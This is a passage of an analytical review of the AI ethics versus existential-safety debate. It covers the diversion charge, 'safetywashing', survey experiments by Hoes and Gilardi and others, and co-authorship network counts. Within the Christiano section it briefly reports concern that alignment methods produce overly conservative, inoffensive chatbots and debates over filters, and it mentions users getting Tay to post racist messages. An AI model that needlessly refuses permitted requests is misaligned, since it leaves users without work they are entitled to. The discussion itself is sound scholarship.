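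This argument works against people who call the danger too speculative to discuss, but less well against the diversion charge, because a danger can deserve attention and still take it from something else. The rule also doesn't settle how to divide a budget between two dangers that both meet its threshold. Price would like one community to work on both, and regards the quarrel between the camps as itself a distraction.

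### The premises, and a verdict on each

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the diversion charge from press coverage and blog posts, without attributing the result to any one critic. The first of their two premises is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

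They then ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk about existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has risen sharply | No evidence; ChatGPT explains it more simply | Nobody has shown that it would |
| Executives dominate and push self-regulation | Executives are prominent but not alone | Their existing power and money explain it better | It could |
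| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", while allowing that talk of catastrophe could cause some distraction.

The verdict on investment is the most convincing. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, and ChatGPT had come out months before either open letter. But Nature's editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, and it could still have had a smaller effect, attracting perhaps $1 billion of that funding even if ChatGPT explains the rest.

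On the dominance of executives, Swoboda and colleagues observe that academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement. But a list of signatures doesn't show who gets meetings with politicians. They also compare AI executives to tobacco and energy executives, who have long influenced policy and usually play down their products' risks. This comparison explains why politicians listen to AI executives, but it makes the behavior critics want explained, the executives' signing of a statement about extinction, more puzzling.

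The evidence about how companies frame the debate consists of two episodes. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In July 2024 the press reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. In the first episode Google was responding to a scandal it couldn't ignore, which is little evidence of which risks it raises when it can choose the subject. The second doesn't settle the question either, because a company could easily restrict what its staff tell regulators and also give speeches about superintelligence.

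The legislative examples are better because laws are public. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. But legislators had already spent part of a session passing the bill Newsom vetoed, and that is the time critics say gets diverted. Britain's AI Safety Summit, however, emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, which is reasonable, but they don't treat examples on the other side as generously.

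So the verdict rests on about one or two examples per effect, nearly all from the United States in 2023 and 2024. The paper relies on a single 2023 article by Erich Grunewald for its broader claim that attention to present harms has held steady or grown. That article draws on search trends and funding, among other things. With so few examples, it matters who chose them. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter and is among the organizations that critics accuse of causing the distraction. The affiliation is listed on the first page and doesn't make the arguments wrong. But a critic could have chosen other examples and reached the opposite verdict by the same method.

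The reconstruction also leaves out the most direct way that attention could shift. Jecker and colleagues think that extinction is a more gripping subject, so people who hear about it give less thought to anything else. This could happen without hype, executives or legislation, and none of the four effects covers it. With these examples, neither critics nor Swoboda and colleagues have proved whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention or money.

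### Three things "diverts" could mean

People who argue about diversion often mean different things by it. Some mean that present harms get a smaller share of the total, others that they get less than they used to, and others that they get less than they would have if nobody had talked about catastrophe.

Funding for present harms can grow even as its share of the total falls sharply. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on present harms and $20 million on catastrophic risk, and a few years later spend $130 million and $100 million. The share that goes to present harms has fallen from 83% to 57%, but people who work on those harms have $30 million a year more than before.

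Whether concern about extinction diverted money from present-harm work depends on how much that work would otherwise have received, which grant records don't show. If its funding grew to $130 million but would otherwise have grown to $150 million, it lost $20 million. If its funding would otherwise have reached only $110 million, perhaps because publicity about extinction also attracted donors who cared about bias, it gained $20 million.

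Critics tend to complain about the share of attention that immediate concerns receive, for instance when they count headlines. Defenders tend to reply with the total amount, as Swoboda and colleagues do when they say that attention to immediate concerns has not decreased. Both can be right, but neither addresses the charge, which is about how much attention those concerns would otherwise have received.

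The source of the extra $80 million for catastrophic risk also matters. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a philosopher and prominent longtermist, concedes that longtermism endorses moving resources away from present concerns such as the plight of the global poor. This comes close to admitting diversion, but a donor persuaded by MacAskill might otherwise have paid for mosquito nets. In that case the money was diverted from people at risk of malaria rather than from researchers who study biased hiring software, whom this donor was never going to fund.

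Attention may work differently from money. A funder can increase a budget, but the space on a front page and the time in a hearing are fixed. A smaller share of a fixed total also means a lower level, so more attention to extinction leaves less for present harms unless some other subject is cut instead. The charge is therefore more plausible for hearings and headlines than for grants. Readers' concern could also be fixed, or it could grow as a budget can, and the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have run survey experiments to find out which.

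### Where "safetywashing" came from

The charge about credit developed mostly on web forums, among people who worried about catastrophe and had begun to distrust companies that claimed to share that worry. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, takes its name from "greenwashing", in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. The post's main example is Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it.

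The post's AI example is a new company that planned to train models to operate all software with a programming interface, and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The complaint, which had nothing to do with content moderation, was that the company was making AI more capable and presenting the work as safety. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word "safety-washing" in 2018, so the community that studies present harms may have used it first.

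*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, extends the word to cover misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. Its list of methods includes picking whichever approach to safety is most convenient, setting up a safety team with little power, and using "safety" to mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful. The last of these is the core of the credit charge. The post warns that people who are misled may take jobs at harmful companies, and that a company which can get the label easily has less reason to do the difficult work.

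A commenter objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the charge of "safety-washing" could be used to attack people with different views. In response, the post's author distinguished between developers by their reasons. One might study how to stop sexist output as practice for controlling more dangerous systems. Another might think sexism matters in itself. A third might find catastrophic risk too hard, work on sexism because it is easier, and call the result safety. The commenter then described a fourth, a researcher who has examined the arguments for extinction, finds them flimsy, and works on making current systems less harmful. It would be odd to accuse this researcher of safety-washing, since they are making AI safer and describe their work that way.

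That exchange exposes a weakness in the word. Under the broad definition, good content moderation contributes to safety, so calling it safety work isn't safetywashing. A company can still mislead people under that definition, but only about how much of its safety work deals with catastrophe.

### Christiano's complaint

Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), the best-known post on the difference between alignment and its commercial uses. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, treats alignment as a technical problem. He puts the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10–20% and considers that risk the main reason to work on alignment.

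If researchers solve alignment, developers could each decide whether their models write erotica or give opinions on politics. As an alignment researcher, Christiano takes no side in those decisions and wants to influence only whether developers deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He worries that companies will use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that annoyed users will then conclude that alignment means making AI inoffensive.

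People who make the credit charge often cite this post, but it describes almost the reverse problem. The charge is usually that a company gets undeserved praise for safety because of its moderation, whereas Christiano describes alignment researchers getting undeserved blame for it. Readers gave examples of this blame. One recalled that Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on pictures filtered to remove sexual content, and that irritated users had started training their own models. At least one had bought a machine with four high-end processors to do so.

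Others in the same circles objected to filters that block requests the underlying model can still fulfill. They argued that a filter hides the problem, gives a false impression of safety, and mainly protects the company from lawsuits and embarrassment. The objection has some merit, because the chatbot would produce the same output if the filter were removed. But the filter still changes what reaches the public, which is what matters to the person in the fake photograph.

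Both kinds of complaint hold only if the public treats two kinds of work as one. Praise or blame for one may then spread to the other, depending on how people feel about the chatbot. Krueger's account of "wokeness" fits Christiano's fear better than it fits the credit charge.

### The credit charge in premises

Nobody seems to have written out the credit charge as Swoboda and colleagues did for diversion. A fair reconstruction might go like this:

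1. Customers, employees and governments judge AI companies partly by how much they do for safety.
2. Under a broad definition, what they see is a total that adds work on present harms to work on catastrophic risk.
3. Content moderation also pays commercially, so companies would do a lot of it even if nobody called it safety.
4. The total therefore makes companies seem to do more about catastrophe than they do.

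Suppose a company spends $90 million on moderation and $10 million on catastrophic risk. The next year it spends $142 million and $8 million. It can truthfully announce that its safety spending has grown by half, although its spending on catastrophic risk has fallen by a fifth.

The first premise has some indirect support. *Beware safety-washing* mentions a food marketing firm's survey in which animal welfare and "natural" claims on packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of public opinion in Germany and the United States, treats the moderation of a model's output as a matter of safety and cites earlier findings that people generally support moderating harmful content online. Many people would therefore probably think better of a company that moderates its models' output. But the charge also requires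 them to infer that the company is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A parent who takes "safe" to mean that a chatbot won't talk to a child about sex has understood the word correctly without making that inference.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on promises they made to the Biden administration, is a good example of the second premise. Scale AI earned a point for a benchmark related to weapons of mass destruction. Stability AI earned one point for attaching Content Credentials, labels that show where an image came from, and another because those labels help people check whether its tools made an image. This is a sensible way to score whether companies kept their promises, but it would be useless as a measure of work on catastrophic risk, because image labels would count for twice as much as a test for dangerous weapons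 knowledge.

A more specific promise avoids the difficulty. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent systems. The pledge specified both the resource and the purpose, so an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

The third premise is hard to dispute. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages, and no bank would offer its customers a chatbot that did that. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's quick retreat over Gemini's pictures as evidence that companies care about present harms, but it is equally good evidence that companies care about embarrassment. Moderation is still valuable, just as working brakes are valuable even though they help sell cars, but public credit for it partly rewards companies for what they would have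 done anyway. Credit is most useful where it gets a company to do something that loses money.

The conclusion follows only if the audience can't see inside the total.

### What defenders of moderation can reply

One reply to the credit charge is that moderation prevents harm to real people. A 2026 position paper, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, treats child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as an AI safety problem, and few people would deny that protecting children from it counts as safety. Since the charge concerns what moderation does for catastrophic risk, someone can accept it and still want far more moderation. Some people who make the charge overlook this and treat a hateful chatbot as only a public relations problem.

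Moderation also harms people, and a company's safety total is unlikely to include that harm. Hanna and Bender point out that gig workers and contractors label the material from which models learn what not to produce, and that the work is repetitive, badly paid and often traumatic. If safety covers all the harm AI does, the harm to these workers should count against that total.

Another reply is that the same methods address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Christiano partly agrees, since existing systems often do things their designers didn't want, and fixing them gives researchers something real to experiment on. Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but argues that work on existential safety overlaps with work on today's systems. Brauner and Chan likewise thought that dealing with current problems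 could help prevent extinction.

How much this helps a company depends on the method. Christiano is especially interested in training models to be honest, because honesty will matter more when models make claims that people can't check. A developer who stops today's chatbot from inventing legal cases may learn something useful for that future, but one who adds a word to an image generator's list of blocked prompts probably won't. A company that wants credit for both goals could reasonably show what its moderation work taught it about the harder problem, rather than rely on the methods the two share.

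### The charge in reverse

Critics on the other side think that narrow definitions allow safetywashing too. They argue that a company can talk gravely about superintelligence, gain a reputation for responsibility, and still resist rules on what it sells now. Swoboda and colleagues find this argument in a 2024 blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, who says that companies use existential risk to appear focused on safety and so reduce the pressure to fix present harms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute made a similar accusation in 2026, after Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The institute called companies' fearful talk about AI a way to "manufacture public trust".

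Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, suggest why this might be possible. The first risk analyses for nuclear systems, made during the Cold War, established how much risk society would accept, and engineers still judge safety-critical systems against such thresholds. Governments haven't agreed on such thresholds for AI. Without them, a company can largely choose which danger people judge it on, and a danger years away is convenient because nobody can yet say that the company failed. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) raises a related doubt about the word "alignment". If aligned AI does what the people building it want, the word currently means that AI does what a few private companies want.

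Swoboda and colleagues reply that this strategy would be risky, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to want more regulation now. Alexander thinks it would be "incredibly dumb". They may be right about companies that want no rules at all. A company that expects some regulation might still prefer a law about models that don't exist yet to one about the chatbot that brings in its revenue.

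Even people who fear catastrophe have made a version of this charge. In the discussion under *Beware safety-washing*, one reader complained of "existential safety washing" at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both companies had teams working on existential safety, and the reader thought the teams' existence had placated people who should have been campaigning to stop the companies.

Neither definition prevents a company from gaining a better reputation than it has earned. It can count work that its business needs anyway under the broad definition, or make promises about systems it hasn't built under the narrow one. Both charges can also apply to the same company, which could warn a legislature about extinction and publish a safety report that is mostly about content moderation.

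## Survey experiments on talk of catastrophe and concern about present harms

If people can worry only so much about AI, reading a story about extinction should leave them less worried about bias or deepfakes. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read the story or nothing. The two groups should then be alike on average beforehand, so the answers of those who read nothing indicate what the readers would have thought without the story.

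*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The results mostly support the title, with one exception.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. They used different people in each study: 3,000 Americans in Study 1 (February 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2 (May 21), and 4,800 Americans in Study 3 (June 13).

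Each study had a control group, which read no headlines, and three groups that each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential threats, another about present harms (which Hoes and Gilardi call "immediate risks"), and the third about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

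In Study 1, participants rated how likely they thought it was that "AI will cause or be capable of causing the described issue", a measure called *capability*. This combines different judgments, since someone can believe that AI is capable of wrecking an election without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi therefore asked separately in Study 2 about *likelihood*, the chance of an outcome within the next ten years, and *impact*, how significant the outcome would be if it occurred. Study 3 included all three measures, and each participant rated every statement about a given kind of outcome instead of one picked at random, as in the earlier studies, so its ratings should be steadier.

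The results are coefficients, each roughly the average rating in a headline group minus the average in the control group. A coefficient of −0.42 on a ten-point scale means that people who read the headlines gave ratings almost half a point lower, on average, than people who read nothing.

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce about three or four p-values below 0.05 on average. An adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests by increasing the raw figure.

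These are the effects of reading the existential headlines:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Coefficient | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
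| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines became more willing to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so they had taken in what they read. Otherwise, their worries about bias would have stayed the same simply because the headlines had no effect. Six of the seven coefficients for present harms are positive, so if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause ordinary harm too.

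The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is practically the same evidence as 0.049. The adjustment makes the test stricter to prevent false positives, which also makes the title's claim of no effect easier to defend. A skeptic would look at the unadjusted p-value, which is well below 0.05.

Study 3, run less than a month later with more people and a more reliable measure, showed a slight rise instead of a fall. The Study 2 result was most likely a fluke, but half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American. If extinction headlines had made only British readers take present harms less seriously, Study 3 would have missed it.

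The impact scale produced the most worrying result, but its answers are also the hardest to interpret. Whichever headlines they had read, Study 3's participants thought AI less capable of causing existential catastrophes than present harms, and less likely to do so. Yet they gave both about the same impact rating, and rated AI's benefits similarly. Few people who thought about the end of humanity would give it the same score as biased hiring software. Participants may have answered quickly, or taken "significant" to mean something other than "bad".

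### When no effect means no effect

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a sizable one. To show that headlines about catastrophe don't distract people from present harms, researchers have to rule out any fall in concern about those harms large enough to matter.

The American data in Study 3 make it unlikely that ratings of present harms fell by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. For impact, the coefficient and its unadjusted p-value imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4. The same calculation gives −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood and −0.1 to +0.4 for capability. A lack of room on the scale can't explain the result, because ratings of present harms started high and had plenty of room to fall.

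Hoes and Gilardi are more cautious in their text than in their title. They write that they found no consistent evidence that narratives about existential risk "systematically distract" people from immediate harms. That seems right for one sitting with five headlines. Someone who reads such headlines every week for two years might react differently. A fall in concern too small for Study 3 to detect could add up, or wear off by the next morning.

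Ratings also don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can give both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten and still pay more attention to extinction. Rankings come closer to testing the diversion charge because one item can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the first two studies, and also invited people to support a petition for responsible AI development, but the coefficients in the article's main text are all for ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

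### Question order, a doomsday packet and a book talk

An earlier and much smaller experiment, *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, did include questions about policy and money. Friedrich surveyed 82 students for a four-week project in an AI governance course in October 2023, and later posted the work as a preprint. Friedrich varied the order of the questions rather than headlines. Some students had to think about AI safety before giving their views on AI bias, and others had to do the reverse.

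Students who worried about AI safety tended to worry about bias too, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who got the safety questions first did not rate bias as less important and were no less willing to support funding research on it. They supported policies against bias more, with a coefficient of 0.23. Asking about bias first had no significant effect on views about safety.

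The positive result is weak evidence. Three measures in two directions make six comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. A student who has just endorsed rules for AI may also want to sound consistent in the next answer. With only about 40 people in each group, assuming an even split, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large fall in concern. Still, critics say research on bias is losing funding, and Friedrich at least asked people whether they would support such research.

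No direct replication of Hoes and Gilardi's work seems to have appeared. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest newer experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found that it makes little difference. To check that reading could change people's minds at all in one session, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Their analysis covers the 97 Americans in this group who passed a reading test, all of whom answered questions before and after reading.

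Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which, unlike p-values, can provide evidence for "no effect." A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favor of no effect means that the data are seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as they would be if it had one. A factor near 1 means that the data barely favor either hypothesis.

After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000) and less faith in safety testing (about 37). The evidence favored little or no change in their views on how much responsibility users bear when AI causes harm (Bayes factor 4.8), how much developers bear (3.3), and whether AI will replace human workers (7.0). The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

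The result for developers is relevant to Ball's complaint that talk of rogue machines shifts blame away from companies. Participants read short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. Reading the doomsday packet didn't make them noticeably more lenient toward developers. The evidence is only moderate, though, and participants saw different scenarios before and after the reading, which could have hidden a real shift. The packet also mixed catastrophes with other social harms, and nobody asked participants about bias or deepfakes.

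Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, at Harvard in March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

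The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of the world, and there was no comparison group. The result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who hear about extinction take it more seriously, but Kestin and Soares did not ask about present harms, so the newcomers may have become either more worried or less worried about those.

### Which warnings people find compelling

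Jecker and colleagues argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms because the subject is so gripping. A 2025 message test suggests that the American public doesn't find it especially gripping.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

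Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last, while weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the detailed results show that people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

The researchers work for advocacy and communications organizations and take existential risk seriously. They would presumably have liked to find that people respond to it, which makes their result more believable. However, they had also set out to argue that campaigners should talk about something else.

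This method does force a choice, so it measures which warning people prefer when they see several side by side. It can't measure whether hearing about extinction makes the warning about children less effective ten minutes later. But if extinction is the least compelling of six subjects, it is unlikely to take over the public's concern. Editors may still favor it in headlines, because they know people click on many things that would never get them to sign a petition.

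Messages about inequality also did badly, although inequality is close to the ethics community's central subject. So did messages about mental health, mainly because of one about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real. People seem to care most about whether they will have a job and whether their children will be all right, and neither community became known for working on those questions.

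Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, was in the press and prompted people to look up regulation. Search terms are a crude measure, since people can worry about extinction without searching for it.

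Their advice is to campaign on jobs and children to build public demand for rules on all of AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. A researcher who studies chatbots and teenagers could reasonably be wary of this, because parents might join a campaign over a chatbot and later find that the campaign lobbies mostly about superintelligence. That would also divert concern from present harms, in this case because campaigners had talked less about extinction.

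### What happens to agendas

These experiments all measure what ordinary people think, but many critics worry more about what governments put on their agendas. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that Britain's summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven rich democracies discussed rules for AI, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. They describe a "visibility gap" between the consequences AI already has and the risks officials discuss. They say this gap matters most to marginalized communities, who suffer a disproportionate share of the harm and have little say in AI governance.

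A gap like this could open without any change in public opinion, and a survey of voters wouldn't detect it. For example, if the organizers of a summit give six of its eight sessions to loss of control, discrimination and all other topics are left with two, even if every voter in the country thinks discrimination is more urgent.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted what they found into 14 kinds of risk and harm, affecting individuals, society and the natural world. The review covered academic work published up to October 2023, before the summit, and provides good evidence that researchers had documented these harms. They didn't analyze the two governance processes as systematically, so their claim that officials overlooked the harms rests on a reading of the policy debate.

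The objection about agendas and Hoes and Gilardi's result can both be right. The experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but they don't show how it affects agendas, funding, regulators' attention or companies. Silva and Oduro describe the narrow definition as "institutionally dominant" in leading developers' safety frameworks, and a developer can leave discrimination out of its framework however much the public worries about it. The headline experiments also don't test the effects on hype, executives' influence and corporate framing that Swoboda and colleagues examined.

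A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and existential threat was not their main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with the survey Alexander cites, in which many researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, because people can think a disaster fairly possible and still worry more about something else. But the London team surveyed the researchers only once, so the results don't show how they would have answered if nobody had published an open letter about extinction.

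Much less is known about officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, mentions only one earlier study of what American policymakers think about AI. That study covered 690 local officials and dealt with the adoption of technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

This is a serious gap because the public may not have much influence here. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed five countries in June 2025 and found that people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They note that when voters care little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. Researchers could therefore better test the diversion charge by showing Hoes and Gilardi's headlines to legislative staff or grant officers and having them divide a fixed budget between present harms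 and catastrophic risks. The surveys of local officials suggest that researchers could recruit such people, though nobody seems to have run this test yet.

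## Counts of papers and co-authors

Talk of catastrophe could also have changed what researchers study. Researchers leave better evidence than officials do, because every paper has a date, a subject and a list of authors. Several teams have counted the papers on AI safety, but they used very different criteria for which papers to include. One team counted 383 papers from the years up to 2023, and another counted about 45,000.

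### Keywords and a language model

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general and five cover language technology. The other three are AIES, FAccT and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller chose 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "gender bias", "deepfakes" and "worker surveillance". Only 11,831 papers matched any of them.

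The two researchers tested their keyword lists on 225 papers they had labeled by hand. The safety list matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers that weren't about safety. The ethics list did worse, matching 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the others. Because the lists let in so many unrelated papers, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, based on its title and abstract. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions and mostly agreed with them.

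Keywords determined the category of each paper that the model kept. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the rest as mixed. This produced 2,874 safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

The two fields look almost exactly the same size, but that depends on the choice of conferences. AIES and FAccT, the two ethics venues, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. If nearly all of those were ethics papers, a count without these two venues would show about 1,600 ethics papers against well over 2,500 on safety.

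The safety papers also include a lot of work that has little to do with catastrophe. "Content moderation" and "hate speech" are on the ethics list, while "guardrails" and "safety filters" are on the safety list. The language model's instructions use a new method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of a safety paper. So a paper about stopping a chatbot from telling racist jokes could be counted as either ethics or safety, depending on its vocabulary. Critics of broad definitions would call much of this work content moderation, and the count doesn't show how much research deals with catastrophic risk.

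### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller then linked each pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors in the same group. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% went to another safety author. The figure for ethics was 68.2%.

The overall figure is higher than the figures for both groups because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the total but lowers both groups' figures. For example, if there are 591 links, of which 277 join two safety authors, 214 join two ethics authors and 100 join one of each, then 73.5% of safety authors' links (277 of 377) are within their group, compared with 68.2% of ethics authors' links (214 of 314) and 83.1% of all links (491 of 591).

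These proportions match the published figures exactly and leave no room for a third group. Yet 51% of the authors in this network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled these authors, but they can't simply have dropped them. An author counted as pure safety if none of their papers contained an ethics keyword, and as pure ethics if none contained a safety keyword. Every paper in the collection contained at least one keyword, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written one together. If the network had included only pure authors, 100% of the links would have stayed within a group.

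They most likely assigned each mixed author to the side whose keywords that author used more. If so, the 83.1% are collaborations between people who lean the same way, and the text is wrong to call these people "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics, because about half of them have also used the other side's terms.

Even so, 83.1% is well above the roughly 50% that would result if people chose their co-authors at random. But dividing the researchers by any subject would produce some of this clustering, because the papers that link authors also determine their labels. If six people write a paper on reward hacking, it creates 15 links and makes all six more likely to be labeled as safety researchers. Dividing the same researchers into those who work on images and those who work on text would probably give a high figure too. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which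 they had shuffled the labels, but shuffling also removes the connection between people's labels and their papers. A better comparison would be with two other neighboring subfields.

They also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Of the links involving a safety paper, 46.5% went to another safety paper and more than half went to an ethics paper. If the links were random, about 25% would have stayed within safety, so there is still some separation. But these figures are hard to reconcile with two communities that have nothing to do with each other.

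### The few people in between

Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the two groups depends on very few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0% of these chains. They conclude that the exchange between the fields is "tenuous" and would suffer badly if a few individuals left.

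When they shuffled the labels, the top 1% still appeared on 52.9% of the chains, so the same well-connected people would have been nearly as important if the researchers had been divided into two groups at random. The top 5% appeared on 88.1% of the chains with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones. Most of this concentration is therefore a feature of AI research in general, where the head of a large laboratory may be an author on dozens of papers a year. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by a group of social science PhD students, mapped the co-authors of 200 papers, all on safety, and likewise found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held the network together.

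The abstract makes the finding more confusing by attributing more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, whereas the table in the body gives that figure for authors. The mistake remains in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in 2026. It could mislead a funder into paying for a few joint papers when the finding is about people.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of five links or fewer could connect. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is some evidence of distance between the fields. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so a typical ethics researcher was slightly easier to connect to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The share was highest for pairs of safety authors, at 23.6%.

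### Searching for "safe", "robust" and "align"

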